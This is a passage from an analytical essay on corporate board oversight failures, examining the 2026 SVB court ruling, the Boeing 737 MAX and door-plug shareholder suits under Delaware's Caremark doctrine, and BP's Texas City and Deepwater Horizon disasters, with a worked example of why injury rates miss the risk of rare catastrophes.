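HBOS, a British bank that needed a rescue in 2008, looks similar in some ways. Formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, it expanded quickly and relied heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. In *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), two UK regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, concluded that its board lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking. They criticised the non-executive directors, part-time outsiders of whom several had been successful in other industries, for failing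 to challenge the executives effectively. HBOS lost most of its money on bad loans rather than on bonds, so it seems that directors who do not know banking can miss quite different dangers. Still, two failed banks cannot establish that inexperience causes failure, which is a question for statistical studies of bank boards.

### The ruling of August 2026

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, took control of SVB when it closed, including money that the bank's parent company kept there. The parent's successor, a trust, sued to recover $1.71 billion. The FDIC replied that the parent owed it more than that, because the parent's executives had run the bank and mismanaged it. On August 28, 2026, after a trial without a jury, Judge Beth Labson Freeman agreed, and the trust got nothing.

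Much of Freeman's 206-page decision concerns economic value of equity, an estimate of what the bank's assets would be worth, minus its debts, if interest rates changed. SVB's board had approved a policy that limited how much of this value the bank could put at risk. If managers exceeded the outer limit, they had to produce a plan to reduce the risk. Legge reports in *Court Finds FDIC-R Entitled to Fully Offset SVB Financial Trust’s $1.71B Deposit* that Freeman found managers knew they were over the limit, never produced a plan, and kept buying long-term bonds. They bought another $32.7 billion of them in the first three quarters of 2021. Freeman accepted an expert's estimate that these and related errors cost the bank at least $4.52 billion, and put the damage from ending the hedges at about $636 million.

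Freeman found that three board committees (finance, risk and pay), the chief executive, Greg Becker, and Izurieta all knew that the bank was continuously over its limits. They failed to "effectively challenge" the managers responsible, though the company's own rules required them to. She wrote that Izurieta had "virtually abdicated" her role. *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse* (Stempel, 2026) reports Freeman's conclusion that the finance chief, the treasurer and others had acted negligently with encouragement from the board.

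The trust had three main answers. When the trial opened, it argued that regulators were using hindsight to condemn decisions that had been reasonable at the time (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). This is often a good defence, but it is weak here because the bank had set the limits itself before the losses came. The former finance chief, Daniel Beck, acknowledged that SVB had taken sustained "excessive risks" by its own definition (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*).

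Managers also said that they had doubted the model behind the measure, a claim Freeman dismissed as a pretext. They said that they had taken expert advice, but the former treasurer admitted that the bank had disregarded a suggestion from BlackRock, an investment firm that advised it, to hold fewer long-term mortgage securities (Eslinger, 2026, *Silicon Valley Bank Ignored BlackRock's Advice, Judge Hears*). The judge inferred that managers had hired advisers to make their decisions look legitimate.

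Freeman could find the managers liable for ordinary negligence, meaning a failure to take the care a prudent banker would, because the business judgment rule did not protect them. She had ruled on this before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting FDIC’s Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). In California, where SVB had its charter, the relevant statute protects a person who "performs the duties of a director", and courts there have consistently refused to extend the rule to officers. The trust argued that California's highest court would probably follow Delaware, where it said judges had recently given officers similar protection. Freeman found this too speculative. After the trial, she added that officers do not gain the protection merely because directors took part in a decision.

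A board can evidently approve a very bad decision without falling below the legal standard for directors. In December 2022 the directors approved a $294 million dividend from the bank to its parent. On the judge's figures, the bank then had only $303 million of equity after counting the fall in the value of its bonds, and three months earlier that figure had been negative. She ruled that the officers who recommended the dividend had breached their duties and that the payment was voidable. But she found that the directors had not been grossly negligent, because they were resuming an old dividend policy and stayed within the bank's limits on capital.

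The ruling may not be final. At the end of August, a federal appeals court had not yet decided a related dispute over whether the parent company's bankruptcy had wiped out the FDIC's claims against it.

### The separate suit against directors

Freeman's ruling did not order any director to pay, since the dispute was between the FDIC and the parent's successor. The FDIC separately sued 17 former executives and directors in January 2025, alleging gross negligence and breaches of their duties to the bank, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC sues former SVB execs over bank closure* (2025). It is seeking billions of dollars in damages.

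In October 2025 another judge, Noël Wise, refused to dismiss that case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The ruling meant that the FDIC had alleged enough to go ahead. Stempel reported that the suit was still pending at the end of August 2026. The directors were not parties to the case before Freeman, so her findings about them do not decide the FDIC's suit, and the agency will still have to prove its allegations against them.

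### Missing information or a failure to act?

The Federal Reserve and Judge Freeman reached different findings about what the board knew, but both can be right because they describe different dangers and different groups of directors. The Federal Reserve found that managers did not give the full board adequate information, and that their updates did not properly highlight problems with liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash, until November 2022. Freeman found that directors on the main committees knew about the breached limits all along. If their colleagues did not know, the committee members failed to pass on information that had already reached the board.

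The directors had enough information to ask questions about interest rates. A breach of a limit is one of the few warnings that a layperson can use. SVB's policy required a plan when the bank went past the outer limit, but no plan arrived, and a director could have asked where it was without knowing anything about bonds. The *Risk Committee Charter* (SVB Financial Group, 2022) also gave the risk committee a formal duty to oversee the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk it had agreed to take.

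Directors' competence mattered more at the next step. The bank had exceeded its long-term risk limits on and off since 2017, mostly while rates were low and nothing bad happened, so directors may have come to see breaches as normal. In April 2022 managers dealt with one by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits at the bank, which made the risk look smaller without changing the bonds it held. A director who had run risk at a large bank would probably have spotted this at once, but an inexperienced one might well have been relieved that the breach had gone away.

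The board had the authority to stop the purchases or dismiss the finance chief, but it seems to have lacked the will. Nothing in the inquiries suggests that employees or investors would have rebelled, as they did at OpenAI. The Federal Reserve found that the board put short-term profits above risk management and often treated supervisors' complaints as paperwork. After the supervisors' letter of May 2022, the board and managers started many projects to improve controls, but in a ratings letter that August, the Federal Reserve judged that the bank could not fix its weaknesses in the normal course of business (Federal Reserve, 2023).

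By then it was too late for the cheapest remedy, which was to stop buying bonds in 2021, before rates rose, when stopping would have cost the bank only some income. Managers bought the extra $32.7 billion in nine months, and a board that met as often as the average S&P 500 board would have met about five times in that period. Once rates had risen, almost every way of reducing the risk meant admitting to large losses. The directors could still have kept the hedges, which managers ended in July 2022, several weeks after the supervisors' letter. But that letter was about governance and did not warn them specifically about the bonds.

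### Supervisors with more expertise also acted too late

The directors' best defence is that Federal Reserve examiners, who assess banks full-time and could demand any document, did little better. It may seem unfair to expect more of part-time directors. The examiners rated SVB's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021 and called its liquidity strong in May 2021. In three successive annual examinations they noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a presentation to senior supervisors in September 2022 still placed SVB in the group that got the fewest examination resources. Beck cited the bank's satisfactory ratings in his own defence at the trial (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-SVB Exec Defends Bank's Risk Appetite In FDIC Trial*).

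Part of the explanation is that growth strained the supervisors too. Until early 2021, SVB belonged to a group of medium-sized banks, and about eight people supervised it. Their planned hours on the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while it grew rapidly. The Federal Reserve OIG listed examiners' lack of experience with large, complex banks among the problems. A new team of about 20 took over in March 2021, but it needed time to learn about the bank and inherited the old team's good ratings, which made a sudden downgrade harder to justify. So for much of the period, the supervisors, like the directors, were short of experience with large, complex banks.

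The new supervisory team understood a good deal about SVB but was very slow to force changes. Its assessment of the board in May 2022 was right, and by the time SVB failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, and in practice they needed Washington's consent for important steps. They spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and SVB failed before they could deliver it.

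The supervisors' record is therefore good evidence that expertise is not enough without the will to act on it, but much weaker evidence that expertise would not have helped the board. A majority of directors could have stopped the bond purchases at a single meeting, without building a case that could survive an appeal. Other specialists also saw the danger. BlackRock had advised the bank to hold fewer long-term securities, and in mid-February 2023 Federal Reserve staff named SVB in a briefing on banks exposed to rising rates. But on March 1, 2023, only one of the 24 analysts who covered SVB's shares recommended selling them.

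The directors could not safely rely on the satisfactory ratings either, because for most of the years in question the bank was much smaller and a small team had rated it.

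## Boeing: a board with no regular reports on aircraft safety

SVB's directors had set limits on risk, and at least some of them learned of the breaches. Boeing's directors had no comparable system for aircraft safety. According to shareholders who later sued, when a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the subject was not a regular agenda item. The directors settled that suit for $237.5 million, and Boeing gave its board a safety committee, new members and regular reports. In January 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. Boeing can therefore be compared before and after the board reforms, although much else changed in between.

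### Two crashes and a lawsuit

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software new to the model repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. Boeing later faced a criminal charge over the Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation of the aircraft. In January 2021 it reached a deferred prosecution agreement that required it to pay a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to tighten its controls (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*).

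Delaware judge Morgan Zurn decided two shareholder suits against Boeing's directors, one over the crashes and one over the panel. Shareholders brought both on the company's behalf, so any money would go to Boeing, not to them or the bereaved. A board normally decides whether its company sues anyone. Shareholders can take over that decision only by showing that most directors could not judge the matter fairly, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. Shareholders must show this before any trial, with specific facts, many of which come from minutes and board papers that Delaware law lets them demand. The judge draws reasonable inferences in their favour.

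In September 2021 the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn ruled that shareholders had alleged enough for their claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes to proceed. They alleged that the board had no committee directly responsible for aircraft safety, and that its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. By their account, directors did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers did so only occasionally, and their reports were mostly favourable. The shareholders also alleged that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board, so warnings seen by managers did not reach directors.

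Shareholders also alleged that the directors first held a call about the first crash more than three weeks after it happened, and that attendance was optional. The directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own while regulators carried out theirs, and the second aircraft crashed about two weeks later.

Zurn let the claim proceed against the directors but not the officers. In the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors objected that she had seen only a partial record and said they were confident about the full one. They settled before trial, so no court has found the account above to be true. It is what shareholders alleged, with support from Boeing's own documents.

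### Who the directors were

Boeing had thirteen directors at the time of the first crash, and several knew aviation. Dennis Muilenburg, the chair and chief executive, was an aerospace engineer who had spent his career at the company. David Calhoun, the lead independent director, had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral and submariner. Six were current or former chief executives of companies in other industries: Amgen, Medtronic, Duke Energy, Allstate, Aetna and Nortel. The remaining three were a former White House chief of staff, a former US trade representative and a former ambassador.

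Boeing's board was technically narrow, but it had some relevant knowledge. One director, a former airline chief, would probably have understood a report that one faulty sensor could force the plane's nose down, but no one sent him one. The director best able to judge the engineering was Muilenburg, whom the others were supposed to oversee. With more engineers among its outside directors, the board might have asked sooner why it received no such reports.

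The directors had the authority to remove a chief executive. They dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019 and replaced him with Calhoun, without a revolt like the one at OpenAI. By then the 737 MAX had been out of service for nine months.

### What the duty of oversight requires

Directors' duty of oversight goes back to a 1996 Delaware ruling on Caremark, a healthcare company that had faced charges over illegal payments to doctors. Lawyers still call suits over this duty Caremark claims, which take two forms. In a no-system claim, shareholders argue that directors made no real attempt to set up a system for learning about serious risks. In an ignored-warning claim, they argue that directors had such a system but consciously failed to attend to it, usually by ignoring a "red flag", a clear sign of lawbreaking or coming disaster.

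Both claims require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Gross negligence is not enough, so directors who tried to monitor the company but did it badly are normally not liable. Delaware courts treat bad faith as disloyalty, and a company's charter cannot exempt directors from paying damages for disloyalty. Directors rarely record a decision to neglect their duties, so judges have to infer bad faith from what they did. A judge may infer it if the board made no effort to monitor the company's central danger.

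It is especially hard to prove that directors ignored warnings. Plaintiffs must show that the directors saw the warning and that it was so plain that doing nothing amounted to deliberate neglect. The warning must also point to much the same misconduct that caused the harm. For example, a report of loose tools in a factory would not count as a warning about false inspection records.

Delaware courts also give directors wide freedom to decide how much business risk a company should take, but directors may not knowingly let it break the law. Zurn cites a 2022 decision in which another judge noted that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. The oversight duty is therefore strongest where regulators have written detailed rules, as they have for aircraft and food, and much weaker for dangers that no law yet covers, however serious.

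### Blue Bell: from ice cream to the first trial

Charles Elson, who co-wrote the article on "knowledge-captured" boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that for two decades hardly anyone expected a board to lose such a case. He is unusually well placed to see what changed, because he now sits on the board of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texan ice-cream maker.

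In early 2015 Blue Bell's ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Justia's *Articles Posted in Securities Law*. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept new investment on terms that hurt existing shareholders. One of them, Jack Marchand, sued the directors and two executives.

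Blue Bell ran its own testing programme and hired an outside laboratory and an outside auditor (Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*). The board met every month, and managers sometimes mentioned food safety in their reports. But the minutes contained no details of any discussion of it, and the directors did not know about the warnings that preceded the outbreak. The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate disputes, dismissed the suit because Marchand had shown, at best, that the company's monitoring had not worked as intended (National Law Review's *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Suit Against Blue Bell Officers and Directors*).

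Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2019, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. It held that Marchand had adequately alleged a failure to set up reasonable monitoring of a "mission critical" subject (quoted in Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). That subject was food safety, which a company that makes only ice cream depends on. After *Marchand*, directors could no longer cite managers' safety work as proof of a monitoring system, because the board itself needed a way to hear about the danger. Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing two years later.

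Other boards have since settled similar suits. Bloomberg Law lists settlements of $111 million at Cencora, a drug distributor whose directors allegedly ignored suspicious opioid shipments, and $190 million at Meta over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal.

In a September 2025 ruling on Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, poor reporting to the board supported one of the two kinds of claim against directors but defeated the other. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case*, the court held that a board does not have an adequate system if managers choose whether and when to report. But it dismissed the claim that directors had ignored warning letters from the drug regulator, because the reporting was so poor that they may not have understood what the letters meant.

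On February 24, 2026, the Blue Bell case became the first Caremark claim to reach trial. Marchand had died in 2022, and his estate had taken over the suit. A committee of Blue Bell's board, which included Elson, had investigated the claims and decided that the company should pursue them, but handed them back to the estate in 2024. Blue Bell later argued that a $60 million settlement of another suit had already disposed of the claims, but Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook rejected this argument in December 2025.

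The estate argued that the directors had set up no system to oversee food safety. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak. At the trial he testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that managers could walk into his office with concerns (Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026)). That is a poor way to keep a board informed, because the concerns go to the chief executive and not to the directors.

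The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although their testimony had raised doubts about whether the company had any reporting system. Zurn cited the 2019 decision several times in August 2026 but mentioned no judgment from the trial. A ruling could show for the first time what evidence proves bad faith. The court is under political pressure because some prominent companies have left Delaware and Texas law now presumes that directors act in good faith.

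### The settlement and the new committee

Boeing's directors agreed to settle in November 2021, two months after Zurn's first ruling, and the court approved the terms in March 2022. The directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing. The directors admitted no wrongdoing.

The settlement also provided for an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, which the board had already set up in August 2019, and a new safety organisation inside the company that reports to both the chief engineer and the committee. At least three directors had to have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and Boeing had to keep the posts of chair and chief executive separate. BP's board had a similar safety committee years earlier.

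Boeing had begun to recruit directors with technical or aviation experience before the settlement. John Richardson, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, joined in 2019. David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's jet-engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and airline pilot, joined in 2021. Zurn found that every member of the safety committee in the years before the 2024 accident had extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety.

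The flow of information changed even more. The full board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety every time. The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, about once every six weeks. It received a register of safety risks, updates on the programme for employees to raise concerns confidentially, and figures on how much faulty work Boeing had to redo. Managers were supposed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours where possible. On paper, this dealt with nearly every fault that shareholders had alleged in the first suit.

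### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, at about 15,000 feet while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts were missing from the door plug. The fuselage had arrived from the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with defective rivets. To repair them, Boeing's workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug. When they closed it, they did not put the bolts back, record that they had removed them, or have anyone inspect the work.

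The missing bolts reflected problems that went beyond one crew. In its final report of June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its rules on removing parts. It also faulted the FAA, whose inspections had not made Boeing fix repeated lapses of the same kind. By March 2024, an FAA audit had identified 97 alleged breaches of the agency's requirements at Boeing and Spirit.

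Boeing's directors already knew about several of the conditions behind the accident. The table compares what happened in the factory with what Zurn's opinion shows the directors had heard.

| In the factory | What directors had heard before the accident |
|---|---|
| The fuselage arrived from Spirit with defective rivets | Regular updates on Spirit's defects; in October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit |
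| Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs | Boeing had a "new and inexperienced workforce" after the pandemic |
| Workers made no record of removing the bolts | Annual reports mentioned FAA investigations and corrective actions, but apparently not that any concerned removal records |
| Nobody inspected the work before the plug was closed | Workers were wrongly certifying other steps as complete, and two years of remedies had brought no "meaningful improvement" |

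The directors do not seem to have heard about the specific failure that caused the accident, but they had heard a lot about the conditions that made it likely. The persistent false certifications were perhaps the most useful warning, because they showed that Boeing could not fully trust its own manufacturing records. Even a director without an engineering degree could have asked what would happen if the next year's remedies failed too.

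### The second lawsuit

Shareholders sued again, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of red flags and approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or lawfully. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026. She accepted the company's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". The complaint included 95 pages about reports that directors had received, and she took this as evidence that the system was working.

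She thought some of the reports concerned ordinary business risks such as recruitment and delays, while others described problems that managers were already working on or had no proven link to the door plug. She called them yellow flags at most. She also rejected the criticism of the production targets, because managers had delayed some of them when problems arose.

Zurn decided only that shareholders had not alleged facts from which she could infer bad faith. She did not find that Boeing's directors oversaw safety well. Readers can easily miss this distinction in lawyers' summaries. One such summary, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing and its directors, recommends detailed board records partly because they help to defeat oversight claims. That is sound legal advice, but a board could follow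 it without making any aircraft safer.

Shareholders are still pursuing related claims in a federal court in Virginia, where they accuse directors of misleading investors about safety oversight. In Boeing's criminal case, the Department of Justice concluded after the accident that the company had breached its 2021 agreement. A judge rejected the guilty plea that followed, saying it was unclear how Boeing had breached the agreement. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would avoid prosecution and pay another $444.5 million to families of the victims of the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

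### What the repairs changed

The board improved most visibly in how it reacted to danger. After the Lion Air crash, directors allegedly did not hold a call for more than three weeks, and even then attendance was optional. After the door-plug accident, the safety committee met within a day and twice more within a week, and by January 18 it had arranged for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours in 2024 and directors could hardly have waited. Still, the committee already knew the subject and the people involved, which must have made it easier to start.

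There is much less evidence that the board's reforms made Boeing's factories safer. One accident doesn't prove that they failed, since no committee can check every bolt and nobody knows how many accidents the new reports helped to prevent. The committee also had to deal with mass layoffs and rehiring during the pandemic, and with a troubled supplier that made about 70% of each 737 MAX. But false certifications stayed at about the same level from 2021 to 2023, and the FAA's audit found problems well beyond the door plug. The directors had far more information than their predecessors, but it did not lead to enough change on the factory floor.

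Part of the trouble may have been that most of the directors' information came from managers, who usually presented each problem with a plan to fix it. A director who reads dozens of such updates can easily conclude that someone is dealing with everything. The argument that nothing is a red flag if everything is one helped Boeing in court, but it is also true that directors find it hard to work out which of many familiar problems has become urgent. Boeing, like SVB, had some numerical limits, for instance on debris left inside aircraft, but exceeding them does not seem to have automatically led to a board decision.

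The directors could have used their authority to tie production to quality, for example by refusing to let Boeing build more aircraft each month until false certifications fell. In December 2022, managers identified staffing, quality, the supply chain and factory conditions as risks to the 737 MAX's production rate. They moved the target date for building 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023, but still planned to speed up. The FAA tied production to quality about a year later, nineteen days after the accident, by capping output at 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality controls.

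## BP: a safety committee that watched the wrong measure

Boeing's board set up a safety committee only after two crashes, but BP's board already had a committee that monitored safety when the company's Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people. The board had widened that committee's role by April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and killed 11. BP is therefore a good test of whether a safety committee is enough. Before both accidents, directors could learn little about the danger of a large accident from the figures they received.

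### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit when a distillation tower overfilled with flammable liquid. Relief valves sent the liquid to a drum and stack that vented straight into the open air. These overfilled too, and the escaping liquid and gas caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. Many of the victims were in or around work trailers near the stack, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies.

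In its final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the agency blamed the explosion on safety failings at every level of BP. Executives had told the refinery to cut its 2005 budget by a further 25%, although it had suffered three major accidents in 2004. The board's Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee monitored safety, but no director had a background in refining or process safety, the prevention of rare large accidents such as explosions.

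The agency had also urged BP to commission an outside review of all five of its American refineries. BP set up and paid for the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its eleven members included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a professor of system safety and a trade union's refinery specialist. In the terms of reference, BP instructed the panel not to assign blame or look for the causes of the 2005 explosion, so its findings describe how BP ran its refineries but do not establish why the tower overfilled.

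The panel's central finding was that BP had worked hard on personal safety, the prevention of everyday injuries such as falls, and that its success there had given it a "false sense of confidence" that process safety was also sound. The panel also found that people at every refinery tolerated serious departures from safe practice. It did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

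The panel also criticised the directors for not making sure that managers built the process safety systems they were responsible for. It described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

BP's directors and the American workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), both relied on injury figures, which are easy to collect and compare. According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the accident investigators also criticised OSHA for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and giving too little attention to rarer, larger accidents.

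### Why injury rates miss explosions

The usual injury rate is the number of deaths and injuries needing more than first aid, multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the total hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work roughly 200,000 hours a year, so a rate of 2 means about two workers in a hundred were hurt or killed.

Suppose a refinery has 2,000 workers and 40 of them are hurt in a year, a rate of 2 per 100 workers. Managers then run a campaign about gloves, handrails and careful driving. Injuries fall to 20 and the rate falls to 1.

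Suppose also that about once a year something goes wrong that would cause an explosion unless at least one of three safeguards worked: a level gauge, an alarm or an automatic shutdown. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time, so the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Then the refinery cuts maintenance, and each safeguard fails 22% of the time. The chance that all three fail rises to 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22, or about one in a hundred.

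The danger of an explosion has risen tenfold while the injury rate has halved. There is still about a 95% chance of no explosion in the next five years, so the directors will probably see five years of excellent injury figures.

Averaging the figures over more years would not help much. If an explosion would kill or injure 200 people, a 1% chance of one each year adds an average of two casualties a year, far fewer than the 20 injuries the campaign prevented. The rate also counts a death and a badly cut hand as one case each.

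Tests of the safeguards would reveal the problem much sooner. In a hundred tests of each one, failures would rise from about 10 to about 22, which managers could notice within a year. Engineers call such figures, along with counts of overdue inspections and near misses, leading indicators because they can show a growing danger before anyone is hurt. Injuries and oil spills are lagging indicators, which record harm already done. Real safeguards can also all fail together, for example in a power cut, so the true risk is often higher than multiplying their failure rates would indicate.

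BP's later record shows how far the risk of small accidents can diverge from the risk of rare, severe ones. Its injury rate fell from 0.48 in 2007 to 0.43 in 2008 and 0.34 in 2009. BP's own table lists 7, 5 and 18 deaths among employees and contractors in those years. Sixteen of the 18 died in one helicopter crash in the North Sea. The crash shows how one rare event can outweigh years of progress on smaller accidents, although it was not a process safety accident.

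### An expert adviser in place of an expert director

In March 2007 the accident investigators recommended that BP appoint another non-executive director, with professional experience of refinery operations and process safety, and put that person on the board's safety committee. BP said it agreed with the spirit of the recommendation but took other steps. It hired an outside expert to advise the board, set up a risk committee of senior executives and began a quarterly safety report for directors. It also widened the role of the board's safety committee, which had by then become the Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee.

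OSHA cited BP again in 2009 over conditions at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board then complained publicly that BP still had not adopted its recommendation. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, none of BP's independent directors had a background in refining and process safety.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the matter in May 2016. According to its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, it accepted BP's alternative measures partly because BP's board had by then added several directors with relevant backgrounds. That judgment about the 2016 board does not show that the directors in 2010 were well enough equipped.

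The outside expert came from a separate proposal by the Baker Panel, which had recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years, as Chemical Processing reported. In May 2007, BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a chemical engineer who had spent 40 years at the oil company Conoco and its successor ConocoPhillips (BP, 2007). Wilson had served on the panel, which visited BP's refineries, interviewed their staff and surveyed the workforce, so his initial knowledge of the plants came not only from BP's executives.

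This was a promising way to inform a board that lacked expertise, and embedded evaluators at AI labs now have a somewhat similar role. Wilson reported to the directors, not to the managers whose progress he was checking. An adviser can spend more time on one subject than a director who has to follow the whole company. But Wilson had no vote, so he could not stop a project or help dismiss anyone. Directors without technical knowledge would still have had to decide how much weight to give his advice.

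Wilson, the independent expert, reported to the directors on managers' progress with the panel's recommendations, but only the managers could repair the plant. Progress at Texas City was slow. Two years into his term, OSHA inspectors cited the refinery for 439 "willful" violations. In August 2010 BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty for failing to correct hazards there.

The bigger limitation was that Wilson had no responsibility for drilling, because BP had asked him to monitor its five American refineries.

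### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean, was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, as the crew prepared to leave the well temporarily, oil and gas surged up it and exploded. The accident killed 11 people, seriously injured 17 and released about 4 million barrels of oil and gas, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017).

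The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) gives the most detailed account of what BP's directors knew. BP's quarterly safety report, which it called the Orange Book, went to senior executives and the board's safety committee. It covered exploration and production worldwide, and drew on the same measures as a Gulf of Mexico scorecard did.

The Gulf scorecard for 2009 looked reassuring, with no deaths and low injury rates. It had lines for overdue inspections and completed studies of major accident risks, but no figures for either. It also left out kicks, which are unplanned flows of oil or gas into a well that can turn into a blowout if the crew reacts too slowly. The Orange Book did not show directors whether the barriers against a blowout worked, and it set no targets for judging the figures.

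What managers told directors in person is less clear, because the investigators relied mainly on public records for their chapter on the board. An article from Harvard's Belfer Center criticised the national commission on the oil spill for stressing safety leadership "from the highest levels on down" without analysing those levels. The case against the directors therefore rests more on the reports they received than on what they said or did in meetings.

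BP's engineers knew that a blowout was a serious danger. In January 2010 a regional engineering plan listed losing control of a well as one of the two greatest accident risks in BP's Gulf drilling. BP had a method for studying and reducing such risks but did not apply it to rigs it hired. BP owned only one of the rigs it used in the Gulf, so the method left out most of the danger.

### Reforms that had not reached the rig

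After Texas City, BP designed a management system that dealt with process safety much more thoroughly than the old one. It was supposed to cover the whole company, including drilling. In the 2009 annual report, chief executive Tony Hayward told shareholders that 47 of the 54 exploration and production sites had moved to it. He also praised the fall in the injury rate.

The figure of 47 out of 54 did not show how little had changed on the hired rigs. BP's drilling teams in the Gulf were only starting to use the new system when they planned Macondo. They assessed the well with a process from 2001 that aimed to make drilling more efficient. The planners rated the cost of losing control of the well as "medium", at $1 million to $3 million, apparently because they were thinking of a stuck pipe, not a blowout. For a risk of that size, the rules required further precautions only where they would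 pay for themselves, and BP accepted the risk without planning any.

The contract with Transocean had similar gaps. The September 2009 amendment referred to BP's old safety programme. Some stricter process safety requirements were due to take effect in September 2010, five months after the explosion. A separate five-page document was meant to reconcile the two companies' safety rules. Its main table covered six topics, including fall protection, protective equipment and travel, but not blowout prevention.

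The best chance to learn from a warning came on March 8, 2010, six weeks before the disaster, when a kick occurred in the same well and the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to respond. BP's rules required a report in its incident system, but nobody filed one. A BP supervisor later said that filing such reports was not normal practice in the deepwater Gulf and that he had not known of the requirement. Because the kick was not recorded, even a well-designed report to the board could not have included it.

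Transocean made BP's mistake even more plainly. Its board's health and safety committee met only once in 2010, while the audit committee met 17 times. Its bonus formula measured safety mostly by injuries and dropped objects. After 11 people died on its rig, nine of them its own employees, the company paid bonuses for "the best year in safety performance" in its history. The chief executive apologised after a public outcry.

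### Could any board have prevented it?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP's board could have overseen risk more effectively. None of the independent directors on the safety committee had a background in offshore drilling. The investigators argued that directors without that background could end up relying entirely on BP's employees to point out what the Orange Book left out. They raised the question of whether an expert director would have made a difference, but did not answer it.

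That caution seems right, partly because the director they had asked for in 2007 was a refining specialist, who might have known little about deepwater wells. A board that adds one expert after each accident will always be best prepared for a repeat of the last one. Knowledge of process safety carries over better, since the same questions about failing safeguards apply to both refineries and wells.

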